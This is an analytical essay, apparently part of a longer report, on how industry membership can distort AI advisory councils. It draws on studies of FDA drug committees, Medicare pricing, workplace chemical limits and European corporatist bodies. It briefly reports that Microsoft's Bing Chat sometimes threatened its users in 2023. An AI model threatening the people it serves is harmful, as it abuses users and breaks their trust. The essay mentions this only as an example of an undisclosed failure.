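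The biggest obstacle to using opposed advisers for frontier AI is that the opponents often lack evidence. Krishna and Morgan assume that the second expert knows as much as the first, but a consumer group has never seen the tests on an unreleased AI system. If it objects to every reassurance from a developer, true or false, officials learn nothing about the risk from its objections. Putting such a group on a council would make the membership look balanced without producing the benefit shown in Krishna and Morgan's model. Another developer would know more, and on some questions it would be a real opponent. For example, a company that opposed the legal speed limit that Anthropic's chief executive wants would have good reason to attack any weak evidence for it. But neither company would have much reason to mention a danger that both want to keep quiet.

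An opponent without access can still help with the problem Dye described. A former safety tester who works for a civil society group may not know what a developer's test found, but would know that developers normally run it, what the log looks like and which page to ask for. If this made officials 90% confident that a result exists, up from 50%, the developer in the earlier example could no longer hide a risk of 0.7.

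## How can an advisory council distort policy without anyone lying?

In the economists' models, an interested adviser misleads officials by slanting or withholding what it knows. A council can also mislead them when every member is honest. Suppose its members are security engineers who believe that the main danger from AI is theft of the models. They will write an excellent report about preventing theft, and the minister who reads it may never consider other dangers.

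*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of the channels through which companies influence American AI policy. Wei conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, a few of them in Europe. The team did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Wei showed the interviewees a table of possible channels and asked which mattered most. Two of the authors coded the transcripts separately, and the other two settled disagreements.

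Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Influence through academics came up in 10 and information management in 9. The status of technology executives and influence through the media came up in 7 each.

These counts show what experts noticed, not what changed a law. The sample was not random, and people who have just read a list of channels are more likely to name the ones on it. Some channels are also easier to notice than others. Most interviewees did not believe industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence.

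In a later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. They found 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns of corporate capture. Narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" were among the most common. Companies and their allies therefore make this argument often, but the study doesn't establish whether the argument is wrong or whether any of the 249 cases influenced officials.

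### Questions and definitions

A council has time for only a few subjects, and members tend to propose the ones they know. They can debate each of these freely and still never discuss the subjects nobody proposed. An AI ethics researcher told Wei that the attention on text and image generation lets people ignore AI's uses in policing, the military and surveillance. A policy executive at a European think tank thought the stage before anyone drafts a law might matter most, because it determines what the law looks like.

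One sign of distortion is that the council never discusses a subject outsiders keep raising. But the omission alone doesn't show who caused it. In Canada, for example, officials, not the task force, wrote the 26 questions that left out job losses. Early agenda drafts that show who made each change would be better evidence.

A council's definition of "safety" can narrow its work in a similar way. Officials can only require what they can measure, and companies already have measurements to offer. But *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) explains that some harms are much easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult an ethnic group, but the model may still associate that group with more negative words. A council that judges fairness by how often the model insults the group will truthfully report progress,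 even if those associations remain. The paper also cites a study which found that many tests for harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability, so a developer could improve its score on such a test just by building a more capable model.

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies' technical safeguards also give them influence over the law. For example, a company's current practice could become the official definition of safety. A think tank executive told Wei that companies' voluntary commitments "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. If a council's definition of safety would not require any member company to change anything, officials should ask why. The companies may have adopted the practice because it works, but someone outside them should check. Softer wording can have the same effect as a narrow definition, as when Europe's "red lines" became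 "critical concerns".

### Evidence and detail

Companies can also choose which facts to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it, according to Casper and colleagues. A council studying chatbots that spring could have read plenty of accurate material on their uses but very little on this failure.

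Evidence from universities may depend on companies too. Companies fund laboratories, and academics often need a company's computers to study large models, so they have a reason to choose topics the company finds useful. A former congressional staffer told Wei that a company can support people who already agree with it. Professors who agree with the company then get more money and invitations, and a minister looking for an independent expert is more likely to find one of them, even though nobody has had to change their mind.

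Readers can check where a council's evidence comes from by tracing each important fact in its report to the people who produced it and whoever paid them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* for 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. 38 organisations made 55% of all the self-citations, and 13 of them were civil society organisations, while 10 were businesses.

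In the same study, universities and civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did in comments of equal length, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. This is some of the best evidence on whether companies flood officials with more technical material than they have time to check, leading them to defer to whoever supplied it, and it points against that worry. Information overload came up in only one of Wei's 17 interviews.

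Tran and colleagues' findings don't show that advisory councils are free of distortion. They studied public comments, which anyone can read and answer, and many of the companies they count as businesses don't develop AI. They also didn't measure the effect on regulators. A company's most persuasive evidence may need no citation, such as its own estimate of what a test would cost.

Technical detail can also exclude people without overwhelming them. The former congressional staffer compared arguing with AI companies to arguing with the military about its own statistics and said "it feels like you're just losing." A union official on a council might have a good point about who bears the risk of an error but have nothing to say once the discussion turns to how the benchmark was built. This would appear in the minutes as some members not speaking whenever the subject became technical, or officials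 being unable to explain the reasons for a recommendation they had accepted. Some detail is necessary, and providing it is one reason to have a council.

### Access, status and jobs

A council member gets to know the officials who run the council and can phone them later. This matters most while a policy draft is still easy to change, because the official may hear the company's objection before anyone else's. Companies have plenty of access even without council seats. According to figures collected by Wei and colleagues, industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, and 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission that year were with industry. These figures measure lobbying effort, which may not succeed. A clause that changed soon after a private meeting, when nobody had publicly asked for the change, would be stronger evidence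 of influence.

Officials may also adopt the industry's view of the world without noticing, which scholars call cultural capture. One of Wei's interviewees said some executives present "the builders" of AI as the people who understand it, and the builders' lack of worry as proof that others needn't worry either. Another said politicians like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Executives often know more than their critics, so deference isn't always a mistake. To test themselves, officials could read some memos with the names removed and see whether they still find the executive's more convincing.

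This kind of influence is easy to overstate. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the commission that regulated railways, predicting that it would grow more and more inclined to take the "railroad view of things". The letter shows only what one interested observer expected to happen, as Carpenter and Moss (2014) pointed out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, but scholars have often quoted it as proof that the railways captured their regulator.

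The prospect of a job could also influence officials, or academics on a council who hope for consulting work, even if no company offers them anything. An official who might want to work for a developer in two years already has a reason to avoid annoying it. Two of Wei's interviewees brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted it. O had been critical of the technology industry as an official, so his case shows a company gaining a well-connected lobbyist rather than an official going easy on a future employer. One could look for such leniency by comparing the decisions of officials who later joined companies with those of colleagues who stayed. But this comparison could be misleading, because companies may also want to hire an official who wrote a strict rule, since that person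 knows best how to comply with it.

### What would prove capture?

All of these signs have innocent explanations, so Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard for anyone who claims that an industry has captured a policy. The claimant should define the public interest in a way that critics could show to be wrong, and then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. The claimant must also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited isn't enough.

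In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic harm from the largest models, arguing that rules on AI must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Critics might say that industry had captured the decision.

It would be hard to establish what the public interest was in the case of SB 1047. Carpenter and Moss allow the public interest to be defined either by what elected majorities repeatedly choose or by weighing benefits against costs. The legislature passed SB 1047, but Californians had also elected the governor who vetoed it, and a year later he and the legislature agreed on SB 53. Weighing benefits against costs would require an estimate of how much SB 1047 would have reduced the chance of a catastrophe, which would be largely guesswork.

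The shift is easier to show, since SB 53 relies more on disclosure than SB 1047 did, which is closer to what SB 1047's opponents wanted. Industry action is also clear, since Andreessen Horowitz fought SB 1047. But it is hard to show that the industry's opposition caused Newsom's veto, because members of Congress from California also opposed the bill, on grounds much like his. Drafts of the veto message, records of his meetings, or a comparison with bills he signed despite industry opposition might show whose arguments changed his mind. A single veto also doesn't establish the consistent or repeated pattern that Carpenter and Moss expect of capture.

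The charge is plausible but unproven. California did enact SB 53, so if the charge is true, it probably describes what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, in which an industry makes regulation less useful but the public is still better off with it than without it. The remedy for weak capture is to strengthen the law, whereas strong capture may justify scrapping or replacing it.

Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard for capture may miss some real cases. It also excludes honest mistakes, because it requires the industry to knowingly push policy away from the public interest. The engineers who wrote only about locks would not have captured anyone, though their minister would be just as badly advised. An official who suspects a gap in a council's report should therefore investigate without waiting for proof of capture.

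### Two opposite accusations

Some critics accuse AI developers of exaggerating extreme risks to win rules that burden their rivals, and others accuse them of playing down risks to avoid rules. Both are possible, but the two problems call for different remedies.

The accusation of exaggeration follows an old economic theory that established companies use regulation to keep competitors out. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. The former congressional staffer told Wei that a large company could get its existing practices written into law, which would cost it little and force competitors to spend money to catch up. The people warning about the risk can be sincere. Baptists, for example, supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers benefited from the same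 bans.

However, only three of Wei's interviewees discussed effects on competition, and one of them, an economist, doubted that rules would keep rivals out, saying that such barriers don't apply to "billion-dollar training runs". A company that can afford such a run can presumably afford the paperwork. The argument is weaker for small companies that adapt other people's models, but SB 53 exempts them from its heaviest duties.

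Most of Wei's interviewees worried more about weak rules, or none. Some pointed to companies' attempts to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence on AI with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used scientific doubt to delay regulation. They also criticise a 2024 article that asked for strong evidence before governments commit to major AI rules. Five of its 17 authors had company ties that the article did not disclose, including Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of World Labs, and Joelle Pineau, then at Meta and later on Canada's task force.

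The authors should have disclosed those ties, but their argument could still be right, since a rule against an imaginary danger wastes money and attention. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence as one camp. They want rules that produce evidence, and the California report that Li helped lead recommended some, which doesn't look like an attempt at delay.

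Some kinds of evidence could help separate the two accusations from each other, and from the possibility that a company means what it says:

| Evidence | If it exaggerates | If it plays risks down | If it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimates of risk | Lower than public ones | Higher than public ones | The same |
| Changes it requests in private | Costly duties for small rivals | Exemptions and voluntary wording | Changes that make the rule work better |
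| Treatment of a model it calls dangerous | Sells it as usual | Avoids calling it dangerous | Restricts it, even at a cost |
| Response to a rule for large developers only | Loses interest | Opposes it | Supports it if it would work |

The evidence about Anthropic is mixed. The private version of its August risk report was somewhat more alarming about research speed than the public one, which is mild evidence that the company played down a risk. But Anthropic gave up sales by keeping its Mythos model from the public. That makes it less likely that its warnings about the model were just a sales pitch.

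People who accuse others of capture can have motives too. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (Yackee, 2022) studied 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration and argues that those who lose a policy fight apply the label differently from those who win. An investor who dislikes a safety rule can sincerely call it a gift to big companies, and an activist who wanted a stricter one can sincerely say that industry weakened it.

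Sometimes the industry and the public want the same thing, a possibility Carpenter raised in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013). For example, a rule requiring developers to guard their models against theft would protect their investment and also keep the models away from criminals. A council full of developers might well recommend such a rule and be right to do so.

Some influence may be worth tolerating for the information it brings. In the formal model in *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, an industry can produce more information when it has a chance to sway an official, so an official whom nobody can influence isn't always best. Officials still have to work out how much of a recommendation serves the public, which they can do partly by changing who gains from it. For instance, if developers wanted a rule under which the government paid to guard their models, officials could ask whether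 the developers would still support the rule if they had to pay for it themselves.

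## Do committees with more industry members give different advice?

The best place to check is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because no AI council allows as clean a comparison between members with and without industry ties. The FDA asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve certain new drugs. Members vote on the record and must declare their financial ties to drug companies, so researchers can compare how members with and without ties vote after hearing the same evidence.

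Voters with ties to a drug company have typically done paid consulting for it or own some of its shares, and most are not company executives. Studies of their votes therefore measure the effect of a fairly modest financial interest.

### Votes on new drugs

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, reviewed the transcripts of all 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voter declared a financial tie. Seventy-six meetings included a usable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. The researchers compared voters with and without ties within each of these meetings. Those with any tie were 10% more likely to favour the drug (the plausible range was 3% to 17%). For example, if 60 of every 100 voters without ties said yes, about 66 of every 100 with ties did.

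That estimate rests on only 23 meetings, because a meeting can't show a difference between voters with and without company ties if the vote was unanimous or nobody had such ties. Voters with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to favour the drug, which is puzzling because a competitor's shareholders should want it to fail. Ties to the drug's own maker had no clear effect.

Lurie and colleagues suggested several reasons. Only 11 meetings could be used to test the effect of ties to the maker, too few to detect much. The FDA may have screened out the people with the most worrying ties of that kind. Or advisers with ties to any drug company may like drug companies in general, in which case they could favour a product even when it profits a rival of the company they have ties to.

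*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It separated members with ties only to the sponsor (the company seeking approval) from members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. The study reported its results as odds ratios. Because these are hard to picture, the last column of the table converts them into votes, using an invented baseline in which 60% of members without ties vote yes.

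| Member's tie | Odds ratio | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Sits on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

The gap between 60% and 64% could easily be due to chance, but the two larger gaps probably aren't. The obvious explanation is that ties to several companies partly cancel out. A cardiologist who consults for five drug makers loses little if one of them has a bad year, while one who advises a single company has more reason to protect that relationship.

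But companies choose their advisers, and a firm will naturally invite a doctor who already thinks its drug works. That doctor might have voted yes without being paid. The odds ratio of almost five therefore describes how such people vote, not necessarily how the payments affected them. An official picking a committee may not care about the difference, since a panel full of the company's advisers will lean towards yes either way. The difference does matter for the remedy, because a doctor who already believed in the drug won't change their mind if made to return the money.

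Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies of the drug committees and found mixed evidence on whether members' financial ties are linked to their votes, with some studies detecting no link. The evidence on members of the public who speak at the meetings was much more consistent. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times higher odds of praising the drug. Selection probably explains a lot of this difference, because companies are unlikely to pay for patients harmed by their drugs to attend, and Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to the meeting.

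### How votes can shift while the verdict stays the same

Lurie and colleagues also recounted the votes without the members who had ties. In no meeting did the verdict change.

A typical meeting had about 13 voters, and 28% of voters had a tie to industry, or roughly four people per meeting. If each of the four is six percentage points more likely to vote yes, the committee gains an average of 0.24 yes votes per meeting, or about one every four meetings. An extra yes vote changes the verdict only if the committee would otherwise have fallen just short, and 34 of the 76 committee votes were unanimous.

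In the recount without the conflicted members, the vote became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at only 8. This is weaker evidence of a tilt towards the drug than it looks, because the researchers measured the margin in votes. Suppose all 13 members of a committee back a drug and four of them have ties. Removing the four cuts the margin from 13 to 9, even though everybody agreed. Committees back most of the drugs they see, so removing any four members at random would usually shrink the margin too.

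A few members with industry ties may not change a committee's verdict, but many can if the other members are divided. In 2005 a committee considered the risks of three painkillers. The ten members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for keeping the drugs on the market, compared with 56% for members without ties. Without those ten members, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs. This was one meeting, and it became famous because the gap was so large, so it is a poor guide to how large the gap usually is.

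Officials also don't have to follow the advice. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, found that the FDA usually did what its advisers recommended. When they disagreed, it was more often the FDA that favoured approval. Members' industry ties can't explain the approval of a doubtful drug that their committee voted against.

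### When Congress removed the conflicted experts

In 2007 Congress limited how many experts with financial ties could sit on the committees and how large those ties could be. A change like this helps researchers isolate the effect of membership on advice, because the new members joined for a reason unrelated to any particular drug.

Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that the average expertise of members dropped sharply after the law. Members also became more likely to vote for approval, the opposite of what the law's supporters expected. If company money had been causing many of the yes votes, removing it should have made members less likely to vote for approval.

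However, the FDA decides which drugs to send to a committee, and it consulted committees less often over the following decade. Committees may therefore have seen a different mix of drugs after the law, and a rise in yes votes could just mean better drugs, though a different mix would less easily explain the drop in expertise.

Cooper and Golec also found that the answer depends on who counts as conflicted. Members with ties under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, while those with ties under a broader definition were significantly less likely to. The number of industry members on the President's council also depends on the definition used.

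It is harder to tell whether the conflicted members voted well. An earlier report, *FDA Advisory Committees* (Golec and Cooper, 2015), compared votes with the FDA's final decisions and with share prices. When the FDA went on to approve a drug, conflicted members were about 40% less likely than others to have voted against it. The report treats this as a hint of better judgement, but a member who always voted yes would never have voted against an approved drug. The FDA also knows how the committee voted before it decides.

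The share price test has a similar flaw. Committees with conflicted members accounted for 55% of the sample but only 42% of the approval recommendations that surprised investors. These committees may have read the evidence correctly, or investors may have known that a friendly panel would recommend approval and already bought the shares. The institute that published the report has a Pfizer lawyer on its board of overseers, which is a good reason to check its reasoning, but the reasoning would have the same gaps whoever sat on the board.

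### Doctors who advise on doctors' pay

The most careful evidence on whether a committee's membership affects its advice comes from Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for the elderly. Medicare pays doctors from a price list, and a committee made up mostly of doctors from different specialties advises it on how much work each procedure takes. One or more specialty societies survey their members and propose a value for the procedure, and the committee then votes. Medicare accepts about 90% of the committee's recommendations.

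*Industry Input in Policymaking* (Chan and Dickstein, 2018) examined 4,423 of these proposals from 1992 to 2013. It measured how closely the proposers' interests matched the committee's by comparing the procedures each specialty performs. Hand surgeons and orthopaedic surgeons, for example, do much of the same work, so a price change tends to help or hurt both. When the match was one standard deviation closer (a typical amount of variation), the committee recommended a price about 10% higher.

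Chan and Dickstein had to account for the possibility that friendly specialties perform harder procedures, which deserve higher prices. Several specialties could often have made the same proposal, and which of them did so depended partly on factors such as whether a society had the staff to run a survey. As a result, similar procedures could reach the committee with sponsors that were more or less friendly. After adjusting for who normally performs a procedure, the researchers found that how closely its sponsors matched the committee was unrelated to other features of the procedure that predict its price.

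Nearly all the variation in closeness came from who made the proposal, and only about 4% came from changes in who sat on the committee, so the 10% is not the effect of adding industry members. The study mostly shows that a committee is generous to people whose income depends on the same things as its members' income. Chan and Dickstein estimated that more than doubling the seats for internal medicine would raise that specialty's revenue by less than 1%. Surgeons on the committee already bill for the same office visits, so they protect the price of those visits anyway.

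For the friendlier proposals, the societies also surveyed fewer doctors and got fewer replies, which fits Dewatripont and Tirole's argument that people search harder for proof when they face an opponent. Closeness may have helped convey information that is hard to check, such as how difficult an operation is. Private insurers, which set their own prices, followed Medicare's price changes more closely when the changes came from friendlier proposals. Chan and Dickstein take this as a sign that those Medicare prices contained more information overall. They may be right, but an insurer might also follow a price because the specialty behind it bargains hard with everyone.

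The total effect was modest. If every proposal had been equally close to the committee, about $1.3 billion a year in Medicare spending, or 1.9%, would have moved between specialties. Emergency doctors, who share few procedures with anyone on the committee, would have gained 17%.

### Safe levels of workplace chemicals

A committee on workplace chemicals had much less shared evidence to work with than drug committees and Medicare's doctors do. Since the 1940s the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private association despite its name, has published "threshold limit values". These are concentrations of a chemical in the air that its committee believes nearly all workers can breathe day after day without harm. Many countries adopted them, and in the early 1970s the United States turned almost the whole 1968 list into law.

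For *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, Castleman and Ziem (1988) read the committee's published reasons for its limits on just under 600 substances. For 104 of them, the committee had relied heavily on unpublished information from companies, and for 15 of those it had no other information. From 1970, staff from Dow and later DuPont worked with the committee as consultants and took the lead in drafting limits for their own employers' products. Outsiders could rarely check the results. When New Jersey's health department asked 17 companies for the documents behind their claims, nine replied with old papers or comments, and the department never received most of the material.

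Castleman and Ziem gave stronger evidence of dependence on companies than of bias. They judged case by case whether company information had been important, and accepted that other experts would draw up slightly different lists. They also didn't test whether the 104 limits were laxer than the rest.

The committee's former chairman, Herbert Stokinger, replied in 1988 with *Threshold Limit Values: Any Alternative?* The question in his title was fair for the early decades. No federal law covered most workplace hazards until the 1970s, and companies held most of the data, so a committee that refused company data would often have had to guess. Stokinger had tried for years to get this data, and in 1969 he called the chemical industry's contribution "pathetic". The committee had even invited companies to submit data anonymously, but it got little or nothing of value, and company doctors worried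 that lawyers could subpoena the files.

Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official who had served on the committee for many years, complained in 1975 that industry representatives often proposed limits "much above the action levels used in their own plants". One of the limits, for ethylene glycol, was a concentration that volunteers could not stand for more than a few minutes. Elkins was only one member, but if he was right, the companies were asking for weaker protection than they already knew how to provide.

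Companies could also slant the evidence without a seat on the committee. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, quoted a DuPont memo written in 1966, before any DuPont employee had joined the committee. According to the memo, reporting data to the committee was particularly important where DuPont thought a limit was "too low". Even if every figure DuPont sent was accurate, the committee would have heard mostly about chemicals that seemed safer than expected.

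*But They Are Not Thresholds* (Roach and Rappaport, 1990) tested the limits against the committee's own sources, using 158 pairs of figures that each gave an exposure and the share of people it had harmed. The limits followed the usual exposures in industry much more closely than the harm. This suggests that the committee based the limits on what factories could achieve. Company influence would explain that, but so would the simpler fact that the committee weighed health against cost, as it had said from the start.

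Comparing the committee with a second body helps a little. When the American workplace safety agency updated its rules in 1989, it again relied on the committee's limits, although the government's own research institute had recommended different ones. For 59 substances on which the two bodies disagreed, the legal limit was typically two and a half times as high as the institute's. The average gap across all chemicals, including those on which they agreed, must have been smaller. The agency also left out 42 substances for which the institute had a recommendation, solely because the committee had never set a limit, so nobody on the committee had to argue for leaving them unregulated.

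### Who gets a seat

All of these studies examine what advisers did while serving on committees. A larger body of research is about how advisers came to serve, and people often cite it as if it showed what they did once appointed.

Balla and Wright (2001) studied appointments to a council that advises the US Environmental Protection Agency on drinking water. They argued that Congress uses such councils to keep an agency in touch with the groups that mattered when the law was passed, and found that the council's membership broadly reflected those groups. On this view, an industry-heavy council may reflect which groups had power in Congress several years earlier.

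The European Commission runs hundreds of expert groups, and two studies of them seem to conflict. In *Getting a seat at the table*, Chalmers (2014) used data on more than 800 groups and nearly 3,000 organisations, and found that organisations with seats tended to have more resources, interests at the European level and existing ties to officials. Chalmers attributed this more to "capital and capture" than to the Commission's need for expertise.

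Rasmussen and Gross (2014), in *Biased access*, agreed that business dominates the committees but disputed that the Commission favours it. They compared the committees' membership with the European Union's register of interest groups. If two thirds of registered groups are businesses, random selection would give them about two thirds of the seats. Business groups had no general advantage in selection by this measure, but organisations that work across Europe did, especially on permanent committees. A bigger lobbying budget also helped, though more for some types of group than for others.

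Both can be right, because they use different benchmarks. A register lists groups that could afford to lobby in Brussels. An official who picks fairly from that list will still appoint a committee made up mostly of companies, and consumers who never joined a group won't be on the list.

Committee members who represent patients or consumers can also have ties to industry. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) studied these representatives on the FDA's drug committees. At 38% of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11% of meetings, the group had taken money from the maker of the drug under review. The researchers did not study how the representatives voted, so the figures don't show whether these ties had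 any effect.

Much less is known about how committees arrive at their advice once members are appointed. Redert and Bursens (2024) noted in *Understanding bias better* that scholars studying the councils that advise European Union agencies have mainly examined whether business gets more access, and have left open whether the councils' work also favours business.

### Which came first, the council or the policy?

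Suppose one government prefers voluntary rules and another prefers binding ones. The first appoints a council of executives, who recommend voluntary rules, and the government adopts them. The second appoints a council of professors and passes a strict law. A comparison of the two would link industry councils with light regulation, even if neither council's advice affected its government's decision.

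This selection problem affects every AI advisory body in the record so far. Canada's AI minister had spoken against heavy regulation before he appointed a task force, and the White House made American leadership its council's goal before anyone asked the council about risk. If either country adopted light rules, that would be weak evidence that its advisers caused them.

Comparing members of the same committee avoids this selection problem, because the same officials chose all of them. But it misses any influence that members have on one another. If a persuasive member with industry ties convinces everyone else to vote yes, the measured gap between members with and without ties is zero. Lurie and colleagues tested for such an effect by checking whether meetings with a larger share of conflicted voters were more favorable to the drug, and found no relationship. However, that test compares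 meetings about different drugs, so it has the same selection problem.

Selection can also hide an effect. If the FDA screened out the most partisan experts, those who remained would look fairly harmless, but that wouldn't mean the screening was unnecessary.

### How much of this applies to AI?

The reassuring results come from closely supervised committees. A drug company must run trials and give the results to the FDA, where scientists who review many drugs a year examine them. A committee member who oversells a drug is speaking to people who have read the same data. Members of the President's council can see Meta's safety tests only if Meta shares them, and the federal testing centre can't make up for the missing information.

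The members' financial interests also differ in size. In Lurie and colleagues' sample, under a fifth of the consulting ties were worth more than $10,000, whereas Mark Zuckerberg's stake in Meta is worth well over $100 billion. The FDA's committees include an industry representative, who can't vote. Nobody has measured how advice changes when executives and investors hold twelve of thirteen seats, and the 10% from the drug committees doesn't estimate that effect.

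Pham-Kanter's result on mixed ties probably supports including several rival companies on a council only for questions on which their interests conflict. Approving a drug helps one company and often hurts its competitors, so a member with ties to both has reasons to vote either way. Rival AI developers have similarly conflicting interests on open models, but probably not on compulsory safety tests.

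Chan and Dickstein's study of Medicare suggests a better way to count industry seats. They looked at whose incomes rise and fall together rather than at job titles. By that measure, a company that rents computing power to AI developers belongs with the developers on any rule that would slow down training, even if it has never built a model, while an airline that buys AI tools might not.

The warning about lost expertise probably applies more strongly to AI, since so few people outside the companies have worked on unreleased models. This supports appointing former safety testers and evaluators as much as executives.

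The chemical committee is the closest match to AI. Companies held most of the data, the government had few scientists of its own to check it, and some of the harm, such as cancer, took years to appear. But this committee also provides the weakest evidence that industry members caused any difference in advice. AI councils may be even harder to study, because they seldom take recorded votes on a single question, and advice about a rare catastrophe can't be checked, even roughly, against a regulator's later decision or a share price.

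Some checks don't require a long wait. In Medicare, weak evidence was one sign of a friendly committee, so if the council's report on AI risk arrives on time, readers can see how much of it relies on test results that an outsider could verify. Elkins's complaint suggests another check. Frontier developers set internal thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards, and if their executives recommend a looser national threshold, officials can ask them why.

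## What did bodies shared by employers, unions and the state achieve?

Long before AI, several European countries had to decide how far to trust advice from companies with a lot at stake. They put employers and unions on the same bodies, often with independent experts or officials. These bodies offer some evidence of what an AI advisory council might do if companies had to share the seats with other groups.

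### What each side gives

Under corporatism, the state gives a few recognised organisations a say in policy in return for information, compromises that both sides can accept, and their members' compliance. Pay is the clearest example. A government that wants lower inflation can change taxes, but employers and unions set most wages. If a union federation agrees to modest pay rises and its members keep to the deal, the government gets wage restraint it could not easily have imposed.

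Johansson's *Undermining corporatism* describes two conditions for this exchange, taken from the political scientist PerOla Öberg. The organisation must represent its group and be able to control opinion within it, and the state must be able to guarantee the organisation real influence. If the members strike anyway, or ministers ignore what everyone agreed, one side has made concessions and got nothing in return. Parliament still makes the final decision, so the state can act alone if the organisations can't agree.

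*Still the Century of Corporatism?* (Schmitter, 1974) makes monopoly central to its definition of corporatism. In the pure form, the state recognises only one organisation for each group, and in return that organisation accepts some state control over how it chooses leaders and what it demands. Without this monopoly, two rival unions might each promise workers more than the other, and neither could then restrain workers' demands. Real systems are looser. *Corporate Pluralism in Danish Law-Making* (Damgaard and Eliassen, 1978) found many kinds of groups using several routes to influence Danish laws, and no support for the idea of a monopoly.

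Giving organised groups this much power could easily lead to capture. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1982 that strong interest groups slow an economy down, because each gains from policies that make the country poorer. Yet Sweden had strong groups and its economy grew well after the Second World War. According to Econlib, Olson explained this by arguing that Swedish organisations were "encompassing", meaning they covered so much of society that they took account of the damage narrow policies would do. Practically all unionised manual workers, for example, belonged to one large organisation.

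A hypothetical example shows why a group's size matters. Suppose a policy would bring a group's members €10 million and cost the whole country €100 million. If the members make up 1% of the economy, they bear about €1 million of the cost and gain €9 million overall. If they make up half of it, they bear €50 million and lose €40 million overall. In general, a group with a share s of the economy gains from a policy if the benefit to its members is greater than s times the cost to the country. The 1% group will therefore support policies that cost the country up to 100 times what its members receive, while the 50% group will support only those that cost up to twice what its members receive.

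So even a very broad organisation may back some wasteful policies. The arithmetic also depends on the cost falling evenly. If it falls mostly on outsiders, such as the unemployed or people abroad, a large membership makes less difference.

Governments sometimes helped create these broad organisations. Blom-Hansen (2000), in *Still Corporatism in Scandinavia?*, reviewed a decade of research, including Öberg's finding that the Swedish state pushed unions to centralise in the 1920s and 1930s. The state threatened to regulate how unions made decisions and offered them influence over labour market policy. In the 1960s it gave civil servants the right to strike on condition that their central organisations made the decisions about conflicts.

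The table describes three of the best-known shared bodies. Only the Dutch one is mainly advisory. The other two helped make or carry out rules.

| Body | Seats | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch Social and Economic Council, since 1950 | 12 for employers, 12 for unions, 12 for independent experts | Advises cabinet and parliament; helps to administer a few laws |
| British Health and Safety Commission, 1974 to 2008 | A chair and up to nine others: three chosen after consulting employers, three after consulting unions, the rest after consulting local authorities and others | Proposed regulations to ministers, approved codes of practice, oversaw the inspectorate |
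| Swedish agency boards, until the early 1990s | Employers and unions, in numbers that varied by agency | Ran state agencies, many of which could issue binding rules |

### The Dutch council

The Dutch council (SER) gives a third of its seats to people who represent neither employers nor unions. Most of these "Crown members" are professors, according to SER's *The Social and Economic Council of the Netherlands*, and they include representatives of the central bank and the official economic forecasting bureau. A Crown member chairs every committee that drafts advice, and is supposed to find a compromise when employers and unions can't.

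A report takes about six and a half months on average. The committee meets in private five to eight times, and the unions and employers' associations need several weeks to consult their members. The full council then discusses the draft in public. The cabinet can reject the advice but must explain why.

Members back more than 80% of the council's reports unanimously, according to SER's *Frequently asked questions*. That figure is slightly inflated because about 17% of the reports are unrequested, and the council normally writes those only if it expects everyone to agree. But even if all of those were unanimous, at least three quarters of the requested reports would be too. Unanimity shows that both sides can accept the text, but it could still be wrong, or vague on the points that divide them.

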